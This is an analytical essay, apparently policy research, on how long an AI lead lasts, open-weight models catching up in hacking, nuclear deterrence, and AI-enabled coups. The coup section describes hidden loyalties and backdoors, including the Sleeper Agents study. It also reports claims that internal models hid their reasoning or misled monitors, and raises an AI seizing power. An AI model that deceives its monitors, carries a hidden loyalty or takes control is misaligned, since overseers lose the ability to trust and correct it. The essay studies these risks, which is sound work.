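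Herr and colleagues note that others had already found one of the five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers' leak. That is 20%, but five flaws are far too few to say much about the rest of the NSA's stockpile.

### Does AI make rediscovery more common?

Ablon and Bogart suggest that exploit makers and public bug hunters rarely found the same flaws partly because they used different techniques. If thousands of people now point similar AI models at the same code, they will probably find many of the same flaws. Anyone who built an equivalent of Mythos could presumably find many of the unrepaired flaws that Krishnan described.

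The evidence from 2026 is indirect, because it doesn't measure how often two searchers find the same flaw. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reports that researchers are getting better at finding flaws with open-weight AI models, whose learned parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI was shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in an attack. AI could even make searchers less likely to find the same flaws for a while, if it reveals so many new ones that each searcher finds a different set. Repeating the 2017 studies with AI-discovered flaws would help to settle this. In the meantime, an agency that relied on skilled searchers being rare has less reason to trust its old NOBUS judgements.

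### How far behind are open-weight models?

A rough measure of how long an AI monopoly lasts is the time open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed models, which developers keep on their own computers. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its first estimate of this lag for hacking. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

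AISI used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher, and gave each model five attempts at each. It also had the models attack simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, was four months behind on the narrow tasks and almost seven months behind on this network. AISI put less weight on the network result because it had fewer networks than narrow tasks, and because a model may get stuck through poor long-term planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

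AISI also warned that its estimate did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the latest closed ones. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before those jumps.

The first test after this warning suggested that catching up might take a while. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the institute and its American counterpart, covers a model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models completed it six and seven times. The evaluators also asked it to build exploits for 41 known flaws in Chrome. It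 never ran code of its choice on the target, which the best models did for about 20 of the flaws. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* likewise reports no verified successes on its hardest set of tasks.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, closed much of this gap within months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, finds that the model did about as well on three new simulated networks as a Mythos model from June. Moonshot had released its weights in early November.

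| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new networks | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | 4 to 5 months |

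If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, an open-weight model matched the April jump within about seven months. But the comparison rests on few attempts. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on one network Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. Differences this small could easily be chance. The networks also had no human defenders, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

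Closed models were still ahead in December. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete the institute's hardest network, but two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had done so. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

The lag in general ability appears shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, combines many tests into one score and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the score an open-weight model has now. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because no better open-weight model had appeared in those 29 days. The lag grows between releases and drops when a strong open-weight model appears, so any single figure depends on the date of measurement.

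These estimates can also misstate one holder's lead over another. Raschka notes that developers may have had stronger models in private for months before releasing them. If so, the true lead is longer. But a Chinese company or the Chinese government could match an American model without publishing the weights, and the United States would then lose its monopoly earlier than the open-weight lag suggests.

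### What could lengthen or shorten the lag

The size of the best models is one obstacle to catching up. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written the week Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, guesses that running a model of that kind might take around 100 advanced chips and cost $10,000 a day. An imitator would also need the software tools that let the model act on its own, and Anthropic had revealed little about those. The essay says open models usually trail closed ones by 6 to 18 months and predicts that they will fall further behind in general ability. It says they might keep up in hacking, though, because developers can train them on the enormous amount of public code.

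The cost of running a model may restrict who can use it even after the weights are public. Uren wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desktop computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro is still far too large for a desktop graphics card, since its roughly 3 trillion parameters would take up about 1.5 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. But an attacker can rent the hardware, and Martin reports that each successful attack in AISI's tests cost about $42.

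Chip controls might lengthen the lag for Chinese developers. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which makes it harder to train large models and to run many copies of them. According to Moonshot's announcement on its Kimi website, K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training. A company with fewer chips might not have made the same gains, but the controls had not prevented Moonshot from getting enough computing power to make them. One cannot tell how much the controls delayed Moonshot without knowing how quickly it would have caught up given an unlimited supply of chips.

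Developers can also catch up by training a model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. This saves them some of the work of finding out what good answers look like. American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing this on a large scale. The stronger model's developer can make distillation harder by hiding the model's reasoning or blocking accounts that seem to be collecting training data. Restricting a model to a few approved users, as Anthropic did with Mythos, also limits copying, whatever the reason for the restriction.

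It is unclear how much Moonshot's progress owed to distillation. The company attributes Kimi K3's gains to its own innovations in model design, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at building exploits. That would make sense if the models it learned from refused such requests, leaving it no answers to copy. A Chinese commentator, 佘 (2026), writes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that there was a lull of more than two months in leading Chinese releases after American companies strengthened their defences, and that many people took this as proof that Chinese developers depended on copying. He thinks K3.1 Pro refutes this because it improved despite the defences. But K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, which came out before the lull, so its success cannot rule out earlier copying.

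Theft could end a lead much faster than distillation. According to Gilli and Gilli, engineers working from stolen plans for a fighter jet still have years of work to do. A model's weights, by contrast, are the finished product, so a thief who copied them would need only the chips and tools to run them. The company would still have its own copy, so it might not notice the theft.

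## Would sole possession of much more capable AI be decisive?

The American nuclear monopoly did not let the United States dictate terms to the Soviet Union, and it ended after four years. Some writers expect a monopoly on very capable AI to be different, because the holder could use the AI to pull further ahead. They think it could bring what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead, in technology and in other respects, that is large enough to bring the whole world under one power's control. Its holder could impose its will on every rival and keep doing so, which is much more than winning a war or getting its way in a crisis.

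Whether sole possession would be decisive depends largely on how suddenly AI improves. In *Superintelligence 7*, a 2014 discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in Katja Grace's online reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a budget of $1 billion. If the team became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. At 10,000 times, it would account for only a modest fraction of the world's output. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast progress could be decisive, especially if it surprised most people, but otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

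### From a head start to domination

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, use the name "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first to build superintelligence will overpower everyone else. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. AI becomes able to do most AI research, so progress speeds up.
2. Whoever gets there first, even by a few months, pulls far ahead.
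3. The leader turns its better AI into weapons, hacking ability or economic growth that rivals cannot answer.
4. It then uses threats or force to stop rival AI programmes, which makes its lead permanent.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence, perhaps by using a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also overcome their nuclear weapons, perhaps by finding all their submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a missile defence that nothing could get through.

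Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is more confident in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that such things will be possible. He expects superintelligent AI to hack into and disable much of an enemy's military. He also imagines millions of mouse-sized drones sabotaging nuclear forces, and robot factories building thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Members of Grace's reading group had already argued over this comparison. Some pointed out that superior technology explains only part of the Spanish victory, because the Spanish also had many local allies and brought diseases to which they were immune. Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his AI forecasts, replied that an AI could find human allies too.

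### How much can AI speed up AI research?

Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working around the clock, each doing world-class research 100 times as fast as a person. On paper, that equals a million researchers. They consider a case in which AI progress becomes only ten times faster, which would still fit a decade of development into a year. The speedup might be much smaller than the increase in research labour because experiments also take time and computer chips.

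AI was already doing a substantial part of this work in 2026. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, from October of that year, says that AI coding agents had taken on a crucial role in AI engineering, arguably an early stage of AI improving itself. But programming is only part of the research, which limits how much faster coding can speed it up. Suppose that coding takes up 60% of a project's time and agents make it ten times faster. The project then takes 6% + 40% = 46% as long as before, so it goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the speed-up would be only 2.5 times until AI also took over some of the remaining work, such as deciding what to try and interpreting the results.

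Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by Miles Brundage and Grace Werner that extending a lead is harder than catching up, because each further increase in computing power and data improves AI by less. But AI might discover more efficient ways to train its successors, which could then discover even better ones. Nobody knows how long this could continue before the discoveries became too difficult.

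### What happens to a six-month lead?

Suppose two sides develop AI along the same path, with one six months behind the other. If capability doubles every 12 months, the leader is 2<sup>6/12</sup>, or about 1.4, times as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every two months, the leader is three doublings ahead, or 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 times as capable. So if progress speeds up, a six-month lead that used to mean a slightly better product might mean having something different in kind.

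The table shows the change from slow to fast growth. In month 0, the leader's AI becomes good enough to take over AI research, and the time its capability takes to double falls from 12 months to 2. Its capability at that point is set at 1. The follower's AI reaches the same capability six months later, and its growth speeds up in the same way.

| Month | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio |
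|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.79 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.89 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 8 | 16 | 2 | 8 |

The ratio stops rising once the follower's progress speeds up too. According to Amadori and colleagues, believers in the dominance doctrine expect the gap to grow ever faster. That would require the doubling time to keep shrinking. If it fell to one month, a six-month lead would give a ratio of 64. If progress instead slowed near some limit, the follower would almost catch up, however far behind it had been.

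The example leaves out anything the two sides might do to each other. The follower could steal the leader's model or train its own on that model's answers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach only level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means they can keep out the most capable states. The leader could sabotage the follower or buy up the chips the follower needs.

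"Eight times as capable" also has no fixed military meaning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that very advanced AI might be decisive against a country that had only today's AI, but not against one whose AI was slightly weaker than the leader's. So an advance that would be overwhelming today may bring little advantage by the time anyone achieves it, because rivals will have advanced too. If a decisive advantage took ten doublings of capability (a factor of about 1,000), a six-month lead would be enough only if capability doubled about every 18 days.

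Amadori and colleagues quote an early pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 or 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. By December 2026 this had not happened, at least in hacking, where Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well in British tests as an Anthropic model from June. But AI was not yet running the whole research process, so this result doesn't rule out a much larger gap once it does.

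Very rapid progress could also defeat the leader's purpose, since a government benefits from a decisive advantage only if it can control the AI that provides that advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a sudden acceleration would make losing control more likely, because developers would have less time to test each system before relying on it to build the next.

### From better AI to better weapons

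Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. The American-led coalition was, by his estimate, 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. It won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks superintelligence could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years might be just as decisive.

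At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress, but a lead of six months would be worth only five years. For a six-month lead to be worth 20 years, military technology would have to advance 40 times as fast as usual. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only a few months could still be decisive if AI improved fast enough, because one side might have superhuman hackers before the other did.

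Fearon, whose bargaining model explains how a monopoly becomes leverage, disputes another assumption behind these comparisons, that inventing a weapon is the slow part. He does so in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND. Even if AI had a brilliant idea for a swarm of drones, people would still have to build the factories and settle thousands of details, and the armed forces would then have to learn to use the swarm. Many of those involved would have different goals and keep useful information to themselves. Fearon concludes that the greatest military benefits may go to countries that can reorganise their defence industries, an ability that depends more on government and society than on AI.

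The delay between invention and use does not necessarily shorten the lead. If both sides need three years to field a weapon, the side that invents it six months earlier will also field it six months earlier. But the rival has those three years to find out about the weapon and prepare a countermeasure, and it may be able to build the weapon faster.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding similarly argues that countries gain more power from spreading an important technology through their economies than from inventing it first. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led in the science behind the chemical industry, but the United States became the leading industrial power partly because it had enough trained engineers to use new machine tools widely. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) applies similar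 reasoning to the United States and China, describing their competition as a marathon to spread AI rather than a sprint to invent it.

Aschenbrenner thinks that automated factories could raise annual growth to tens of percent, making the leader's economy far larger than its rivals' within a decade. If the leader grew by 30% a year and its rival by 3%, the ratio of the leader's economy to its rival's would increase about tenfold in ten years. But if the rival also reached 30% growth after six months, that ratio would increase by only about 12%. Economic growth is therefore a slow way to turn a short lead into domination, unless the leader can stop others from adopting the same technology.

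Ding's history may be a poor guide if AI can do much of the work of adoption itself. Earlier technologies spread slowly partly because people had to learn to use them, whereas an AI system could help to redesign a factory or train its workers. But building a power station would still take time, partly because concrete has to set. Hacking has the fewest of these delays because a new attack is software and needs no factory.

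### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

Unlike Iraq in 1991, China, Russia and the United States all have nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that as long as nuclear deterrence lasts, AI will not necessarily let one such state completely dominate another. If AI undermines deterrence, it could make one state unrivalled. A LawAI commentary adds that AI capable of undermining deterrence would gravely threaten international security whoever won the AI race.

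Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive. He points to North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. North Korea's bombs now make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States has not forced it to give them up despite having a much larger arsenal. Fearon thinks even enormous AI-driven growth would not change this, because a country with nuclear weapons can destroy an invader's cities without first defeating the invader's army.

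To escape that threat, an attacker would have to destroy almost all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, intercept those that survived, or stop the rival from using them. The countermeasures in the table come from Fearon's chapter.

| What the attacker must do | How AI might help | How the rival could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Find submarines | Track them with satellites and underwater drones | Move them to large lakes, or hide weapons on the seabed |
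| Find mobile launchers | Combine data from many sensors | Use decoys and other kinds of deception |
| Intercept missiles | Build huge numbers of cheap interceptors | Use missiles that change course, or smuggle bombs in beforehand |
| Disable command systems | Hack the computers that carry launch orders | Disconnect them from outside networks and use printed codes |

Fearon accepts that these efforts to restore deterrence could bring new risks. A bomb hidden in a foreign city could go off by accident, and its discovery could start a war. But these options make it hard for an attacker to be confident of success. Hacking might also disable a command system only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

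If a rival has ten missile submarines and an attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each one, the attacker has only a 60% chance (0.95<sup>10</sup>) of destroying them all. At 99% each, the chance rises to 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten risk of losing several cities. The attacker also could not be sure of these percentages, since it can't rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy. Fearon doubts that even very capable AI could reliably estimate the odds of success for an operation with thousands of uncertain steps and no previous trials.

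In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that cost has protected nuclear forces more than physics has. Radar satellites can sometimes detect a moving submarine's wake, and satellites with lasers might detect a submarine up to 200 metres deep in clear weather. Nobody has built enough of these satellites, or enough underwater drones, to follow every submarine all the time. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s, AI could make it ten times cheaper to develop and build military hardware.

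In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so defending costs more than attacking. AI would reverse this if it cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, but that is a hundredfold reduction. The tenfold reduction he predicts would only make the two prices equal, and the defender would probably need several interceptors for each missile in case some missed.

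His evidence for a tenfold reduction is also incomplete. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development makes up 28–48% of spending and administration another 21–22%. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by between a half and about two-thirds. The rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper production and parts. Pimpale expects parts to become much cheaper because their prices also include a lot of design and testing. For example, a device that satellites use to orient themselves can cost more than $100,000, though its components may cost only a few thousand.

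Timing may be a greater problem for his argument. In a longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to turn a large enough AI lead into the ability to disarm a rival. Long before then, a rival six months behind would have AI as good as the leader started with, and could use it to make its missiles cheaper and harder to find. Pimpale replies that the leader could overcome each countermeasure faster than its rival could devise another. That might be true if the leader stayed far ahead, but a lead of a few months would not be enough unless AI was improving extremely quickly.

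In *Triple Risk*, Matthew Rendall and his co-authors raise a different objection to Fearon, who doubts the value of trying to define superintelligence because, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of it. They reply that being hard to conceive of doesn't make something improbable. Viruses, for example, were hard to conceive of before modern medicine. Speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

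The reply is a good reason not to treat Fearon's list of countermeasures as proof, and Fearon himself says he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. But the reply gives no reason to think that any particular method would work, or that a country could develop it before its rivals had similar AI. It therefore supports uncertainty about nuclear deterrence more than it supports Aschenbrenner's prediction that the country leading in AI would face "no contest".

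Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so Fearon's argument applies to them only if a nuclear power would fight for them. He notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and he expects AI to offer similar advantages in disputes over territory that no nuclear power considers vital. He also concedes that a country could gain a great advantage in conventional war, at least briefly, if it had the only AI that could both disable enemy communications and find every intruder in its own systems. A lead of a few months could be long enough to seize an island like Taiwan, even if it was far too short to disarm the United States or China.

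## Can a small group use an exclusive capability to seize power at home?

A lead of a few months may be too short to disarm a nuclear rival, but a group can seize power in its own country within days, and its domestic opponents have no missiles to retaliate with. George Orwell considered this imbalance between governments and their subjects in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), two months after the bombing of Hiroshima. He thought the most urgent question about the bomb was how hard it was to make. He argued that costly or complicated weapons tend to produce despotism, while cheap and simple ones give ordinary people a chance, though he allowed for exceptions. He thought muskets had helped the American and French revolutions succeed because people could make them almost anywhere. Tanks and bombers favoured whoever controlled heavy industry.

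Orwell expected the bomb to strengthen governments against their own people because it seemed as hard to produce as a battleship. He thought two or three great powers would have it and would probably reach an unspoken agreement to threaten only those who could not retaliate. The result might be an age "as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity". If he was right, the Soviet bomb that Theodore Hall wanted would leave both the American and Soviet governments safer from revolt.

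### The longbow and the Soviet Union

Orwell counted the longbow among the democratic weapons, and its history is a good test of his rule. For over a century it was the best missile weapon in Europe, and small English armies used it to beat much larger ones. France and Scotland repeatedly lost to it, yet they kept the crossbow. Allen and Leeson (2015), in *Institutionally Constrained Technology Adoption*, argue that this was because their rulers feared their own subjects.

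Longbowmen needed years of practice, so a king who wanted an army of them had to encourage much of the population to own bows and shoot well. The same men could then rebel. A ruler had to weigh that danger against the danger of invasion, and in Allen and Leeson's account only England was stable enough to choose the longbow, the better weapon. The French chronicler Jean Juvénal des Ursins wrote that Charles VI, who came to the throne in 1380, promoted archery and that French archers soon outshot the English. According to the chronicler, the king then restricted archery because the archers together would have been more powerful than the princes and nobles.

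This supports part of Orwell's thesis, since rulers would have had no reason to fear the longbow unless it gave their subjects some power. But Orwell treated weapons as a cause of political order, and here the political order determined which weapon a country used. If cheap weapons spread mainly where rulers already feel safe, people may credit the weapons with freedoms that already existed. England was also only relatively stable, since Henry Bolingbroke overthrew Richard II in 1399, in the middle of the longbow's century. The French and Scottish kings apparently preferred losing battles to arming their own people, so a government can have a motive to restrict a capability even when this weakens it abroad.

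The Soviet Union fits Orwell's rule badly. In 1991 it had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, which by that rule should have made its government very safe from its own people. That August, the defence minister, the head of the KGB and other hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Crowds surrounded the Russian parliament, some soldiers changed sides, and the KGB's special forces did not storm the building. The coup failed within three days, and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of the year. *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) points out that Orwell was no better than anyone else in 1945 at foreseeing what would happen when a nuclear superpower collapsed.

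The plotters could not sensibly drop a nuclear bomb on their own capital, and their tanks were useful only if the crews would fire on the crowd. Nor does the bomb seem to have kept the Soviet government in power. A defender of Orwell could point out that the government kept control for 42 years after its first nuclear test, but it still had the bomb when it fell.

### Why a coup needs many people

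Seizing a country takes soldiers, police, officials and technicians, and any of them can refuse, stall or warn someone. Suppose each person a plotter approaches has a 5% chance of exposing the plot, independently of the others. A plot that needs 100 people would then have only a 0.6% chance of staying secret (0.95<sup>100</sup>). If machines could do the work of 95 of them, that chance would rise to 77% (0.95<sup>5</sup>).

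Whether people back a coup depends partly on what they expect others to do. Naunihal Singh, who interviewed participants in Ghana's coups for *Seizing Power* (2014), argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting each other, so they join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore rush to take over a radio station and announce that they have already won. A small group can succeed if enough people believe the announcement, but otherwise the coup can collapse within hours.

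In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops into the parliament building. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that he had received an order to drag lawmakers out but had not followed it. Lawmakers voted that night to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it.

### Replacing the people who could refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, take over an established democracy. In an interview about the paper, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute for AI Strategy, discusses ordinary coups before turning to AI.

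The most direct way would be for a head of state to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. A robot designed to follow every presidential order would have dragged the lawmakers out of the South Korean parliament, while one designed to follow the law might have refused more reliably than a frightened conscript. Whether automating an army makes a coup easier therefore depends on whose orders the machines follow and who can change that. This is why Davidson and his co-authors want firm rules against AI systems that obey only the head of state, set before armies come to depend on AI.

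A legislature could see a president buying robots that answer only to the president, but it might not notice a hidden loyalty. A developer could create one by training an AI system to behave well in tests while secretly serving one person. The paper gives the example of a military robot that passes its security checks and later takes part in a coup.

Researchers have already built simple versions of such hidden behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. The usual safety training did not remove the behaviour. A loyalty that survived years of varied work would be much harder to create, because the AI would have to recognise the right moment by itself. But AI that helps to build its successors could pass a loyalty on to them.

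AI companies consider sabotage of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment", which seems to include hidden loyalties, as low. But a company's own report is weak reassurance if the people who run the company are among the suspects.

### Exclusive access

Orwell's rule gives no clear answer for AI, because training a leading model is a huge industrial undertaking but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. The developer therefore largely decides who can use the model. Davidson and colleagues worry about a few people having exclusive use of AI that surpasses human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. Such a group would not need an army at the start, because it could use the AI to increase its power until a coup became possible, for instance by reading officials' messages to learn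 who would resist.

Someone inside a company could gain exclusive access through a series of ordinary decisions:

1. The company uses its newest model internally before anyone outside can. If the model speeds up research, the gap between the internal and public models grows.
2. To prevent theft, executives limit how many employees can use the model or even know about it.
3. A smaller group can use a version that its developers have not trained to refuse harmful requests, which they keep for testing.
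4. Someone senior decides how to divide the company's chips, and quietly reserves some for private use.

If the company can run 100,000 copies of the model, secretly using 1% of them would provide 1,000 expert workers who would never talk to a journalist. The company might also have fewer employees who could notice this, because AI would be doing more of the research. Each of the first three decisions has an innocent explanation, so an observer could easily miss the change from caution to an attempt to seize power.

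In a government, exclusive access could begin with a national AI project. A president might merge the leading companies' efforts to protect them from spies or to stay ahead of China. Secrecy rules would keep most legislators and judges from knowing what the AI could do, while a few cleared officials used it. A president would need less help from AI to seize power than a company executive would, because soldiers and police already take orders from the government, and if the two acted together they would have both the AI and the police.

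Davidson and colleagues want several independent bodies to have the same capabilities, which is a much more limited proposal than wide release. They recommend that AI developers share their best systems with a range of institutions, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. If a legislature's investigators had AI as good as the president's, they could search official networks for break-ins and test military systems for hidden loyalties. With weaker AI, they might miss what a stronger system had hidden.

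Sharing also creates more holders who might attempt a coup. Suppose each holder has a 2% chance of trying, and a sole holder that tried would succeed 80% of the time. The risk from a sole holder is then 1.6%. Five holders would make about five times as many attempts, so sharing would reduce the risk only if each attempt's chance of success fell below 16%. It might well fall that far if the five watched each other closely, but not if they all answered to the same president or used copies of one model with the same hidden loyalty.

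### What would still stand in the way

A chief executive with a superhuman AI would still work in a building that the police could enter. Courts could freeze the company's money, and an electricity supplier could cut off its data centres. The executive would need physical force to resist, and Fearon's point about drones applies here, since the weapons would have to be built in factories that other people could see. Hacking would be faster, but disabling an army's communications for a day would not make its soldiers obey the executive.

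Rival companies are another obstacle, because a plotter would have to finish before others had similar AI and the competence to use it. Several developers have been close to the front of the field, and an open-weight model matched the April 2026 leap in hacking ability after about seven months. That is ample time for a coup, but probably not for building up enough power to attempt one.

These objections are convincing when a company acts alone and humans still staff the army and the police. They are much weaker when a head of state has already automated both. A court can order a president to stop, but it relies on other people to enforce the order, and in that scenario the president has replaced them.

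A coup might also fail because an AI with its own aims takes power instead. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one participant argued that anyone who attempts an AI-enabled coup makes this very easy. The plotters would have to trust the AI to seize control for them, and they could hardly ask other people to supervise it without revealing the plot. This gives a careful plotter a selfish reason to hold back, though a reckless one might not think of it.

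### Models kept for internal use

A company could make its exclusive access to a model permanent by never releasing it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was using Model 2 heavily, along with Mythos 5, for coding, data generation and work the AI did largely on its own. Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the gain was smaller than that from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier that year. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release.

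By November the gap between internal and public models had apparently widened. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to control them in tests. Many employees no longer believed that anyone could safely release these models. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. One proposal would keep the most capable models inside the companies and give outsiders access only through products for fields such as science and mathematics.

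An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said it was responsible for training and its own use of models as well as for releases, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

The employees worried mainly that the AI would escape human control, not that executives would use it to seize power. Keeping a model internal stops outside criminals from using it, unless someone steals it. But it doesn't prevent misuse by insiders, and it keeps most outsiders from finding out what the model can do. Mills's sources also said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If researchers can't tell what a model is trying to do, they will also find it harder to tell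 whether someone has given it a hidden loyalty.

Her report is some evidence that a check remains, because more than two dozen people knew enough about the problem to describe it and chose to speak. A company that needed only a dozen researchers would have fewer potential whistleblowers, and its leaders could choose its researchers for loyalty.

Mark Zuckerberg objects to internal-only models more strongly than Anthropic does. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026, he argued that safety comes from many AI systems checking one another, so he wants nearly everyone to have superintelligence. He wrote that "the most dangerous scenario" on this view would be for leading AI companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. In his view, even a company that withheld its best model for good reasons would be building a superintelligence that no other system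 could check.

Zuckerberg agrees with Davidson and colleagues about the danger but not about how many people need the capability to prevent it. A rival developer, a court or a legislature could examine an internal model without the company releasing it to the public. Zuckerberg also has a commercial reason for his view, since Meta plans to offer personal AI agents to billions of people. He acknowledges that the heads of all the leading AI companies have extensive authority over releases, and he says Meta's independent directors will approve its safety criteria and review whether each release meets them. As he describes it, that arrangement covers releases, so the directors might never review a model that Meta kept for itself.

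### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A company that alone decides how its AI may be used can restrain its own government, although voters never gave it that power. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on the American military's use of its Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, the company's contracts prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to allow any lawful use. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree, and the company refused two days later.

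According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth responded by designating Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain and ordering all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

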